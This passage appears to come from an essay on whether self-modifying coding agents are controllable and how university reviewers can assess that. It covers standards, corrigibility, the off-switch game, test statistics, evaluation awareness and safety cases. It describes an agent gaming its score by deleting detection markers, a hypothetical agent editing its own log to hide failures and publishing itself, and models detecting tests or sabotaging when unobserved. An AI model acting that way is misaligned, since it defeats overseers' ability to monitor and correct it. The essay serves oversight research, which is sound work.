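For a coding agent, the larger problem is that A and B have to be known. Nobody has a usable equation for how an agent's behaviour changes from one self-edit to the next, and each edit may change how the agent responds to later instructions. So a reviewer can't compute a rank for the student's overnight experiment. The example still suggests asking her whether anything could grow during the run without being affected by any of her commands.

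### Intervening in a system

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish voluntary technical standards, including some for AI. Their specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) defines controllability as the property of an AI system that lets a controller intervene in its functioning. This definition comes from the general AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989. A controller is an authorised human or another external agent, so it can be a monitoring program.

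ISO/IEC require a controllable system to show its state well enough for the controller to control it, and to accept and carry out instructions that change that state. A kill switch therefore isn't enough if the operator can't tell when to use it.

The specification treats a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that does the AI work and an external one that makes it controllable. The AI overseer in the University of Bristol's experiment was hardly external, because the agent could rewrite it.

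A safe state is one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and every uncertain state counts as unsafe. Read literally, this means a self-modifying agent is in an unsafe state after each edit until a person or a test has examined the new version. That would be a sensible default for an agent with internet access, but an odd description of one in a sealed sandbox. "Out of control" is a much narrower term for an unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or execute feasible instructions, for example because a connection has failed. An agent that is deleting other people's files but would stop on command is unsafe but not out of control.

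The specification also counts the drawbacks of control, including the time and energy it takes and its side effects. Stopping a self-editing run on a cluster just before the end can waste all the computing time it has used, unless the team can resume from a saved version. An operator who only suspects a problem may therefore hesitate to stop a run, and saving regularly makes that decision easier.

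The same vocabulary defines "autonomous" unusually strictly. ISO/IEC (2022) use the word only for a system that can change its intended domain of use or its goal without external intervention, control or oversight. A system that merely works without human intervention under specified conditions is "automated". Most products sold as autonomous agents are only automated in this sense, and so are self-editing agents whose score and tasks people have fixed.

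### Whether the person can cope

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, defines controllability as the ability of the people involved, mainly the driver, to avoid a specified harm by reacting in time. Engineers estimate it separately for each hazard, such as a motor that suddenly pulls the car to one side.

| Class | Description | Share of drivers or other road users who can usually avoid harm |
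|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Nearly everyone |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% or more |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

Neighbouring classes differ by a factor of ten, so at most 1% of people may fail in C1, compared with 10% in C2. Engineers combine the class with ratings for how severe the injury is and how often the situation arises to get a safety level from A to D, with D the most demanding. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* gives the example of a hazard that can kill, arises with medium probability and is normally controllable, which requires level B. If fewer than 90% of drivers could cope, the same hazard would require level C.

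The percentages are less precise than they look. Electronic Design points out that the standard doesn't specify which drivers the 90% refers to, or how often "usually" is. Ellims and Monkhouse (2018), in *Agonising Over ASILS*, describe the practical difficulty from their work at Protean Electric, which builds motors into car wheels. When they triggered motor faults in 89 trial runs, drivers generally corrected the steering within half a second, using a reflex they had already practised in gusts of wind. Drivers have no such reflex for emergencies they have never met, and reported braking times range from 0.32 seconds to more than four. A researcher responding to an agent's alarm at three in the morning also has no practised reflex to rely on.

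The standard has a gap when nobody is driving. For cars at automation level 3 or higher, *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) predicts that the controllability class will generally rise to C3, because the person in the car may be unable to take over. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) propose to supplement the driver's reaction with "transferability". This is the car's ability to hand over to a fallback mechanism, such as one that stops it at the roadside, before a fault can do harm.

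They grade transferability from T0, the best, to T3, and compare the class that the designers claim with the class that evidence supports in particular conditions. A car's designers might claim T0 for its fallback when the evidence supports only T2 on a road where parked lorries block the shoulder. That gap of two classes makes the claim invalid for that road unless somebody changes the design or the permitted conditions. The classes have no fixed numerical thresholds yet, so they organise evidence but don't determine how much is enough. The overnight experiment resembles a driverless car because the student is asleep. A program that stops the job by itself protects her, and it has to work in that night's conditions, even if the disk is full or the connection is lost.

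### Control that leaves somebody responsible

A person can be present, awake and able to press a button, and still lack the kind of control that would make it fair to blame her. This problem arose in the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments demanded "meaningful human control" over lethal force without agreeing on what that was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply a theory of it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that being "in the loop" is not enough, because the person may lack information, be unable to influence the part of the process that matters, or push the button by reflex when a light goes on.

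Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility for ordinary actions. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the mechanism behind their decision responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a strong reason to go outside and help a stranger and still be unable to do it. His mechanism fails to respond to a reason he accepts. The two philosophers extend the theory to mechanisms that include machines, and arrive at two necessary conditions.

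The tracking condition requires the system to respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. It covers what the system would do if the circumstances were different. For example, an image classifier told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by checking for snow in the background. It would have called a husky in snow a wolf, so good results don't establish tracking. An agent produced by the Darwin Gödel Machine has the same defect. It got a perfect score by deleting the markers used to detect faked tool calls, so its score no longer depended on whether it faked any.

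The tracing condition requires that every outcome be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. That person need not have been in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving. Similarly, pilots who rely on a collision-avoidance system should check beforehand that the cockpit will let them act as they should. If the designers made this impossible, the designers are responsible instead. By the same reasoning, a PI who approves a self-editing agent should check beforehand that the student will be able to stop it.

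This account captures something that the technical standards miss, but it is a poor safety test by itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. They also leave open whose reasons count, as long as the reasons are human. The student may want the highest score while the cluster's operators want a quiet network, and an agent could track her reasons while ignoring theirs. The account also requires a system to track reasons "verifiably", and it would be hard to show today that any general-purpose coding agent tracks moral reasons across a wide range of situations.

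### Agents with no reason to resist

A stop button works only if the agent doesn't interfere with it, so computer scientists have tried to define agents that would have no reason to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies agents that learn from rewards. If an operator repeatedly interrupts such an agent when it is about to earn a reward, it may learn to avoid the interruption, for instance by disabling the button. A safely interruptible agent learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them.

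Whether an agent has this property can depend on one term in its learning rule. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points by going through a short corridor, but an operator turns it back there half the time, for 0 points. A long corridor, where nobody interrupts, earns 7. Two standard methods, Sarsa and Q-learning, set the value of entering a corridor differently:

Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the action the robot actually took next

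Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best action it could have taken next

The factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and can be 1 here. Sarsa averages the deliveries with the forced retreats and values the short corridor at 5, so the robot takes the long way, out of the operator's reach. Q-learning keeps the value at 10, because carrying on was still the best action available in the corridor, so the robot keeps using the corridor. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible in their sense, and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

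Most coding agents don't learn by either method during a run. But a self-editing loop that keeps high-scoring versions and drops the rest is also a learning process. If the student stops a version for behaving suspiciously and the loop records a score of zero, selection will favour versions that don't get stopped, including any that hide what they do. Discarding the score isn't a complete solution, because a version could then gain by getting itself stopped on difficult tasks. It would be better to rerun the interrupted task and record the reason for the stop where the agent can't read it.

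Corrigibility is a broader idea. Nate Soares and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to describe an AI system that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite the usual incentives to resist. Almost any goal creates such an incentive, because a system will usually achieve less of its current goal if people switch it off or alter it. Nayebi (2026) restates five requirements from their paper. The most basic is that the agent willingly shuts down when someone presses a button. The agent must also have no incentive to prevent the button press, have no incentive to cause it, and pursue its normal goal otherwise. The fifth requirement, that any successor or modified version also obeys the button, is the most important for self-modifying systems.

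Later definitions differ on what must be corrigible, and towards whom. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, requires that an agent not resist attempts by "authorized parties" to change its original goals and constraints. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, applies the term to goals and requires that a goal not create an incentive to avoid proper updates or shutdown. In his construction, the agent predicts the reward it would get if it could prevent updates without penalty, so that actually preventing them gains it nothing. The 2026 version of *Corrigibility Transformation* limits the requirement to changes that people request "through designated channels". Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. That wording excludes an agent that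 would obey a stop command but makes sure nobody wants to give one.

None of this protects against the wrong person giving the orders. On a university cluster, the student, her PI and the system administrators may all have authority over the agent, and they may disagree. Someone who steals the student's password can also give orders through a designated channel, and a perfectly corrigible agent would obey them.

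### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed when a rational machine would have an incentive not to disable its off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can carry out a planned action without asking, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) specifies that the human knows the value of the action, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value.

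Suppose the robot believes that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, a human who never errs allows the good plan and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot gains by leaving the switch alone because it learns from the human's decision whether the plan is good.

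Real people make mistakes. Let the human give the wrong answer with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e. This falls to zero at an error rate of about 43%, and beyond that point the robot does better by switching itself off. That would be annoying but safe. A more confident robot behaves differently:

| Chance that the plan is worth +10 and not −20 | Value of acting without asking | Value of waiting | Waiting is best if the error rate is below | Best choice above that rate |
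|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14e | 43% | Switch itself off |
| 80% | 4 | 8 − 12e | 33% | Act without asking |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | 9.5% | Act without asking |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | 0% | Act without asking |

When a robot is 95% confident in an action, even a human who errs only one time in ten is too unreliable for it to consult. The robot need not be malicious, or even wrong on average, for this to happen. But if its confidence is misplaced, it will bypass the human in the cases where a veto would have helped.

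Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents an objection from critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to the approach of Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley. They argue that a machine that has learned all it can about human preferences has nothing more to gain from asking, and that if it learned them wrongly, it will resist correction. Defenders can answer that a well-designed machine should stay uncertain for a long time. This is true of the model, but somebody still has to build such a machine.

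The agent in the game also weighs a human's interests. An agent that maximised the Bristol team's utility formula would not be uncertain about what the student wanted, because the formula doesn't include her wishes.

### Loss of control

Governments and AI companies discuss loss of control more often than controllability. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common definition clear enough to act on in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries. The most widely cited definition comes from the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by an international group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio. The 2026 edition, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control", where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

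The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), instead required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". If an agent had copied itself to a thousand rented servers, there might be a clear path, finding the servers and shutting them all down, but it would cost an enormous amount. The new wording covers this case, which the old wording arguably excluded. The 2025 edition also said that in the commonly discussed scenarios, a system must have capabilities that could undermine human control and must use them, by design or because of a fault.

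*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* favours the 2026 definition because it keeps attention on catastrophes. That focus would make the definition a poor trigger for a university review. A run that escaped its sandbox for an hour would never meet it, and by the time an incident did, the committee could do nothing.

Other definitions have a lower threshold for loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The Institute for Security and Technology's definition, given in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), applies when a system departs so far from authorised constraints that its operator can no longer prevent or limit unintended outcomes, or return it to an earlier safe state. The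 institute grades warnings from 0 to 5. *Signals in the Noise* likewise treats loss of control as a matter of degree, and notes that a chatbot getting around a guardrail technically counts. If a university reported every such case, there would soon be so many reports that its staff would stop reading them.

All these definitions assume that the reader knows what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) criticises the literature for this, and argues that enough disruption can make people lose control without an AI system gaining any. If a faulty agent fills a university's storage and locks everyone out, nobody, including the agent, controls the storage.

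### One night on the cluster

Suppose the student's agent runs in a container on the university's cluster. The model's weights are fixed, but the agent may edit its scaffold, except for the logging tool, which the student has told it to leave alone. She has given it internet access so that it can install software and save each new version to a public code repository. A scheduler outside the container can kill the job, and the agent can't alter the stored copies of earlier versions.

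At 3 a.m., in round 11, the agent changes the logging tool so that it no longer records failed commands. The shorter logs leave the model more room for the task, and the score rises. The agent then saves the new version to the repository as usual. At 7 a.m. the student notices the missing entries, immediately kills the job and restores the round 10 version, but two strangers have already downloaded the round 11 version.

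| Definition | Was the agent under control? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| Control theory, by analogy | No | No command of hers reaches the downloaded copies |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Not after round 11, though never "out of control" | The log hid part of its state, but the kill command worked |
| ISO 26262, by analogy | No, class C3 | Nobody was awake to react |
| Meaningful human control | No | The agent didn't track her reasons for keeping a full log, though people can trace the outcome to her and her PI |
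| Safe interruptibility | Yes, if the loop ignores the stop | Killing the job taught it nothing |
| Corrigibility as accepting shutdown | Yes | It did not resist |
| Corrigibility as not influencing the overseer | Doubtful | The altered log delayed her decision |
| Off-switch game | No | It published the version without waiting for her |
| EU code of practice | Probably | She could shut the model down, but an instruction had failed |
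| Institute for Security and Technology | Only in part | She could restore round 10 but not withdraw the copies |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Yes | She regained control of the job with one command |

The verdicts differ mainly because the definitions apply to different things. Corrigibility and the off-switch game concern how the model and the scaffold that directs it handle an instruction, and whether the agent has a reason to evade one. The scheduler, the container and the network are part of the agent's surroundings, which an operator can control even if the agent ignores her. The downloaded copies are consequences that remain after the job has ended, and neither an obedient agent nor a reliable kill switch will bring them back.

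Control over one of these can partly make up for a lack of control over another. If the student had closed the network, the agent would still have altered its log and failed the tracking condition, but the copies would have stayed on the cluster, where she could delete them. Microbiologists likewise rely on containment when they work with organisms that take no instructions. Containment fails if people carry the results out themselves, as the student would by publishing the evolved scaffold with her thesis. Others could then connect it to a stronger model.

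A well-behaved model can't make up for open surroundings to the same extent. Even if the agent had followed every instruction that night, it would still have put each version in a public repository, because the student told it to. She could have prevented the downloads by using a private repository, and the gap in the records by having the container's host write the log. Neither measure depends on the model being corrigible, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

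## Whether reviewers can establish that a system is controllable

After choosing a definition of control, a committee still needs evidence that a particular system meets it. The strongest evidence would be a mathematical proof. A well-known argument from the theory of computation is sound, but it limits such proofs less than people often assume.

### Why no test works for every program

The argument starts from the halting problem. Some programs finish, and others run forever, perhaps because they are waiting for something that never happens. Running a program doesn't always show which kind it is, because one that is still going after a year may finish the next day. In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish.

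Suppose somebody had such a procedure, H. A programmer could then write a program Q that reads the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program finishes when given its own text as input. Q then runs forever if H predicts "finishes", and stops if H predicts "runs forever". If Q is given its own text, whatever H predicts about Q will be wrong, so H can't be perfect.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, extended this result to harm. They had in mind a superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any person. Their proof has five steps:

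1. Assume there is a procedure, Harm, that reads any program and its input and always answers correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
3. T can't hurt anybody while it is cut off. So HaltHarm harms people if T finishes, and never reaches the harmful step if T runs forever.
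4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer also settles whether T finishes.
5. T and I could be anything, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Nothing can do that, so Harm doesn't exist.

They define containment as a control strategy that blocks a program if it would harm people and allows it otherwise. Such a strategy requires Harm, so it doesn't exist either. To apply this to a superintelligence, they assume that the machine can run any program, takes the state of the world as its input, and has at least one harmful action available.

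The proof has little to do with intelligence, since a coding agent that writes and runs Python can already run any program, and so can an ordinary laptop. The harmful step could be anything from launching a missile to deleting a file. Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises the result. It shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that this also rules out a general test for superintelligence, so a committee couldn't use one to choose which projects to review.

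The theorem concerns a program's behavior, not its text. A reviewer can search an agent's code for a command that opens a network connection, but no procedure can determine, for every program, whether such a command will ever run.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a broader case in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He observes that nobody has established that people can control a machine more capable than themselves, and he collects arguments from several fields that they can't, at least not fully. One argument is that a perfectly obedient system ordered to disobey will fail whatever it does. This paradox shows that no system can follow every conceivable order, but a laboratory only needs a job to end when the operator tries to end it. Yampolskiy's observation about the missing evidence matters more to a reviewer, because finding fault with proofs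 that a system is uncontrollable doesn't show that it is controllable.

### What a proof can still cover

The theorems rule out a procedure that works for every program, but not a proof about one program. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that an algorithm may still answer the halting problem correctly for some inputs. For example, a program that only prints one line will clearly halt.

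A problem that is undecidable in general can still be solved for a limited class of programs, as one of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples shows. A "busy beaver" is a program of a given size that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops, and no general procedure can identify busy beavers. In 2016, about 40 programs with five internal states remained unresolved. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge completed a computer-checked proof that settled the question for every five-state program.

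A reviewer also doesn't need an answer for every program. A procedure could approve the programs it can prove safe and refuse the rest, including many harmless ones. The theorem rules out only a procedure that approves every safe program and refuses every unsafe one. Universities can tolerate some unnecessary refusals, though not so many that research stops.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) build on this reply. They accept that nobody can check an arbitrary AI system after the fact, and conclude that engineers should assemble systems from parts and operations already proved safe. They also want every system to be guaranteed to halt, since a checker can't judge an output that never arrives.

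An ordinary neural network always finishes, because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple steps for each output. If its input is L bits long, a checker could in principle try all 2^L inputs and judge every output, so whether every output is acceptable is a decidable question. But a prompt of 1,000 characters at 8 bits each gives L = 8,000, and 2^8000 has more than 2,400 digits, so nobody will ever be able to answer the question this way.

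Melo and colleagues reject the objection that undecidability is irrelevant to real machines, whose memory is finite and whose reachable states could in theory all be tracked. They answer that a single megabit of memory already has 2^1,000,000 possible states, and that the checking would take a much bigger computer, which would then need checking too.

They propose a filter instead. A judge program inspects each output, passes it if it is acceptable, and otherwise replaces it with a harmless dummy. The combined system then satisfies the judge on every input, however unreliable the network is. The hard part becomes writing the judge. Nobody can write a program that recognises harm in general, but programs that recognise attempts to write outside a certain folder are routine, and operating systems already include them.

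Agents complicate this because they call a model repeatedly. The loop can run forever even if each call is certain to finish, and a judge's approval of each output doesn't cover their combined effect. A step counter or a time limit on the cluster restores the guarantee that the run will end, but doesn't rule out harm before then.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the idea of restricting programs so that people can check them. They write that formal verification, the mathematical checking of software, works for tasks such as train scheduling, but that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change needs the whole world as its input. This is a fair objection to restricting a superintelligence, but it is weaker for the student's overnight experiment, where the agent needs only 60 programming exercises as input.

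Reviewers still can't prove that her agent is controllable, because it writes new programs and installs them in itself, and those programs can be almost anything. No general checker can tell the good edits from the bad, and a checker that passed only provably safe edits would reject most useful ones. For a large language model inside such an agent, a reviewer can therefore hope for proofs about the container, the file permissions and the time limit, but would have to test whether the model will try to get around them.

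### What clean test runs show

Suppose the student runs her agent 300 times and it never tries to leave its folder. If p is the chance of a failure in one run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which so clean a record would still turn up one time in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

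| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10,000 later runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | about 950 |
| 300 | 1% | about 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 1 |

Reviewers can't tell from 300 clean runs whether an agent never fails or fails once in 150 runs, though the true failure rate may well be zero. A 1% failure rate is acceptable if a failure wastes a night of computing, but not if it puts a copy of the agent on somebody else's server.

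What counts as a run also matters. Repeating Liu and colleagues' self-editing experiment 300 times, at about 40 hours each, would take 500 days. In practice a researcher will test single tasks, which take minutes, and will miss any fault that develops only over many rounds of editing.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the student repeats ten tasks 30 times each, and each task either always triggers the fault or never does, she has ten independent observations rather than 300, and the bound rises from 1% to 26%. The calculation also assumes that she detects every failure. If the runs are independent but her monitoring program misses half of the failures, the 1% bound doubles to 2%.

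The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran into several of these difficulties. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models from Anthropic and OpenAI act as research assistants inside an AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research. The team varied the aim of the research, the method, whether the work threatened to replace the model, and whether a user was present. An AI grader flagged some runs as sabotage. People reviewed a sample of these and found only false alarms, so the team reported no sabotage by any of the four models.

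That is reassuring, but the 3/n rule would not give a valid failure rate here, because the institute designed the scenarios and they are not a random sample of the situations the models will meet. Two of the models also often refused to do the work, and a refusal is little evidence of whether a model would sabotage work it had accepted. Souly and colleagues add that a model inclined to sabotage might do so only when it was highly confident that it would not be caught.

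### When the approved version is not the one running

The 3/n rule also holds only if the system in later use is the one that passed the test, and a self-modifying agent is designed to change. Liu and colleagues' best agent came out of 24 rounds of editing. If a committee had asked for 300 clean runs beforehand, the 1% bound would have applied only to the initial agent, not to any later version.

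One remedy is to test every version. If there are 24 successive versions and the committee wants to be 95% sure that a 1% bound holds for all of them, each version needs about 615 clean runs, or nearly 15,000 in total. The tests would also have to finish before each new version made its first edit, because that edit could pass on a fault.

A short safety test inside the loop, like the one the University of Bristol team proposed, would miss a lot of misbehaviour. A version that misbehaves in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of passing a 20-run test, so a loop that tries hundreds of versions will let many such ones through. Versions can also game the test, as happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine, so the committee needs some tests that the loop never uses to choose between versions.

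Systems also change after approval without modifying themselves. The company that provides a rented model may update it, a software package may gain a new function, or the student may connect her finished scaffold to a stronger model, as Liu and colleagues did. Weight changes are harder to spot than any of these because only the numbers in the files change. In each case, nobody has tested the system now running.

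Approval makes more sense for the parts that the agent can't change. A network block works the same in round 24 as in round 1, provided that the agent can't edit it and hasn't become good enough to break through it. The second condition is a problem because the experiment aims to produce a better programmer. The laboratory should therefore test the container with the most capable agent it can get, not the weak one it starts with. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents from which they should be isolated. The company adopted its current safeguards after a sandbox failure in July 2026, and now advises against relying on sandboxing alone.

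### Models that recognise tests

Even an unchanged model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use if it can tell the two apart. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness and have measured it in several ways, with results that don't agree well.

The simplest way to find out whether a model can tell tests from real use is to ask it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and showed them to 12 models with questions such as whether the exchange was part of a real workflow or an assessment. For each model, it first searched for the set of up to five questions that produced the most accurate answers. It scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination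 gives 1.

The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. Among the closed models, the newest from each company did best. The four open-weight models, the kind a university would probably use, scored between 0.78 and 0.81. The scores probably reflect some sensitivity to style. Every model rated conversations written by Claude models as more natural than those written by others, and who wrote a conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores on real conversations. Li and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. That holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

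Another approach is to search a model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test". This is convenient, but it has become less reliable. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite the UK institute's comparison of two successive Anthropic models:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
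| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

A reviewer who saw only the second row would conclude that the problem had nearly gone away.

Universities that use open-weight models can also examine the models' internal activity. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six such models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They computed a direction in each model's internal activity that separates prompts announcing a real user from prompts announcing an evaluator. In each model's best layer, activity along this direction distinguished real conversations from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet an AI judge found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The internal signal also did not predict which prompts would lead a model to mention a test.

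Donnelly and colleagues found that such signals aren't yet good enough to use as an alarm. They trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. They then checked whether three families of detection methods could predict which answers had the sign. None did so reliably, although the model relied on simple cues. A model may also recognise an exam but miss a safety test. When told that it belonged to the family of models that use the sign, this model marked 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but only 5% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

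Whether a model recognises a test matters mainly if recognition changes its behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) rightly separates recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it. The evidence on whether models act on it is mixed. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, reported an experiment in which they added or removed thoughts about being tested in models' reasoning. According to Donnelly and colleagues, this changed how often the models took covert actions. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a simpler intervention, in which the researchers began each prompt with a note that it was part of an evaluation. Almost all the models they tried this on then showed much less of the bias under study.

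By contrast, Donnelly and colleagues cite work in which similar edits to the reasoning of open-weight models had at most small effects on their answers. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) found that 11 of 15 models mentioned a test in fewer than 5% of cases in every condition. It also left those cases out and found that they didn't explain the main result. But low rates of mentioning a test offer little reassurance, given the comparison of the two Claude models. The experiments that change what a model believes about its situation are better evidence, and they show that behaviour can depend on that belief, at least in some models and tasks.

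A reviewer can estimate roughly how much a model's ability to recognise tests weakens a clean record. Suppose a model recognises 45% of tests and always behaves well in them. Then only about 165 of 300 clean runs carry any information about its behaviour in real use, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 1.8%, which is tolerable. If the model recognises every test, the clean runs give no bound at all. Reviewers rarely know which situation they are in. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. A university committee should also feel free to decline.

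More realistic tests help, up to a point. Souly and colleagues copied the tools and working habits of a real coding assistant, then replayed tasks from their own staff's work. When the models had to pick the test from a pair of records, most did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But the models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, because the tasks were suspicious. Likewise, even if a student makes her test container identical to the real one, an unguarded password file inside it will still look like bait.

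### What a safety case can add

Proofs cover only part of a system, and test results need interpretation. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It is useful mainly because the researcher must explain why the evidence supports the conclusion. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the idea in 1965, and other hazardous industries have since adopted it.

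For the overnight experiment, the main claim might be that no version of the agent can send anything out of the container during a run of at most 24 rounds. The student would support this by claiming that the container has no network connection, that the agent can't change the container's settings, and that the scheduler ends the job after 48 hours. She would give evidence for each claim, such as the configuration file and the result of a deliberate attempt to connect from inside. She would also have to state her assumptions, including that no version becomes skilled enough to break out. A reviewer could then challenge that assumption directly, which is hard to do with a table of test scores.

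This argument doesn't depend on the agent's good intentions or on whether it recognises tests, so it also covers versions that nobody has examined. Companies with widely used products have a harder task, because they have to argue about the model itself. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 rests partly on an assessment of the model's behaviour, so it needs a separate claim that the model couldn't have undermined that assessment. The report discusses evaluation awareness under this claim. If the claim fails, the favourable test results are much weaker evidence.

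In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare the safety cases now proposed for advanced AI with those in older industries and judge the AI cases inadequate. They criticise one example that claims a system "poses no risk" of new kinds of cyberattack and presents evidence, but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. A reviewer of such a case would have to guess why the tests it cites would have revealed the danger.

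Their main complaint is that most AI safety cases start too late. These cases justify releasing a finished system, usually on the ground that tests found nothing wrong. In aviation, the safety case begins with the design and continues until the aircraft goes out of service, and test flights are only one part of it. The criticism applies especially to universities, because much of their research never leads to a release. A safety case that begins at release would come after the risky experiment, or not at all.

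Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves what people have already decided. The student and her PI would write the safety case. Neither is independent, so someone else should look for what they left out. Some AI safety researchers would rather have developers gather evidence than write arguments. The two approaches are compatible if the argument shows which evidence is missing, but a polished document could hide missing evidence just as easily.

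The leading companies don't claim to have solved this. OpenAI now uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reported that in September 2026 the company described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI also advised developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds above which work has to stop. A university's document can be shorter than a company's, because a claim about one closed container over one weekend is much easier to defend than a claim about a product with millions of users.

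A narrow claim also goes out of date quickly. The student's case would lapse if she opened the network, added rounds, connected a stronger model or published the scaffold, even though its test results would still be correct. She should list these changes in the document before the run starts, so nobody has to decide during the run whether the approval still holds.

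## What university ethics committees review now

The student's overnight experiment would rarely reach a university ethics committee, even though a safety case needs an independent reader and the committee seems the obvious choice. This is because the rules for these committees nearly always focus on research participants and personal data.

### The human-subjects boundary

In the United States, the Common Rule, the federal policy on research with people, sets the boundary of what ethics committees review. It applies the principles of the 1979 Belmont Report, which followed scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment. The policy covers research that a federal department conducts, supports or regulates.

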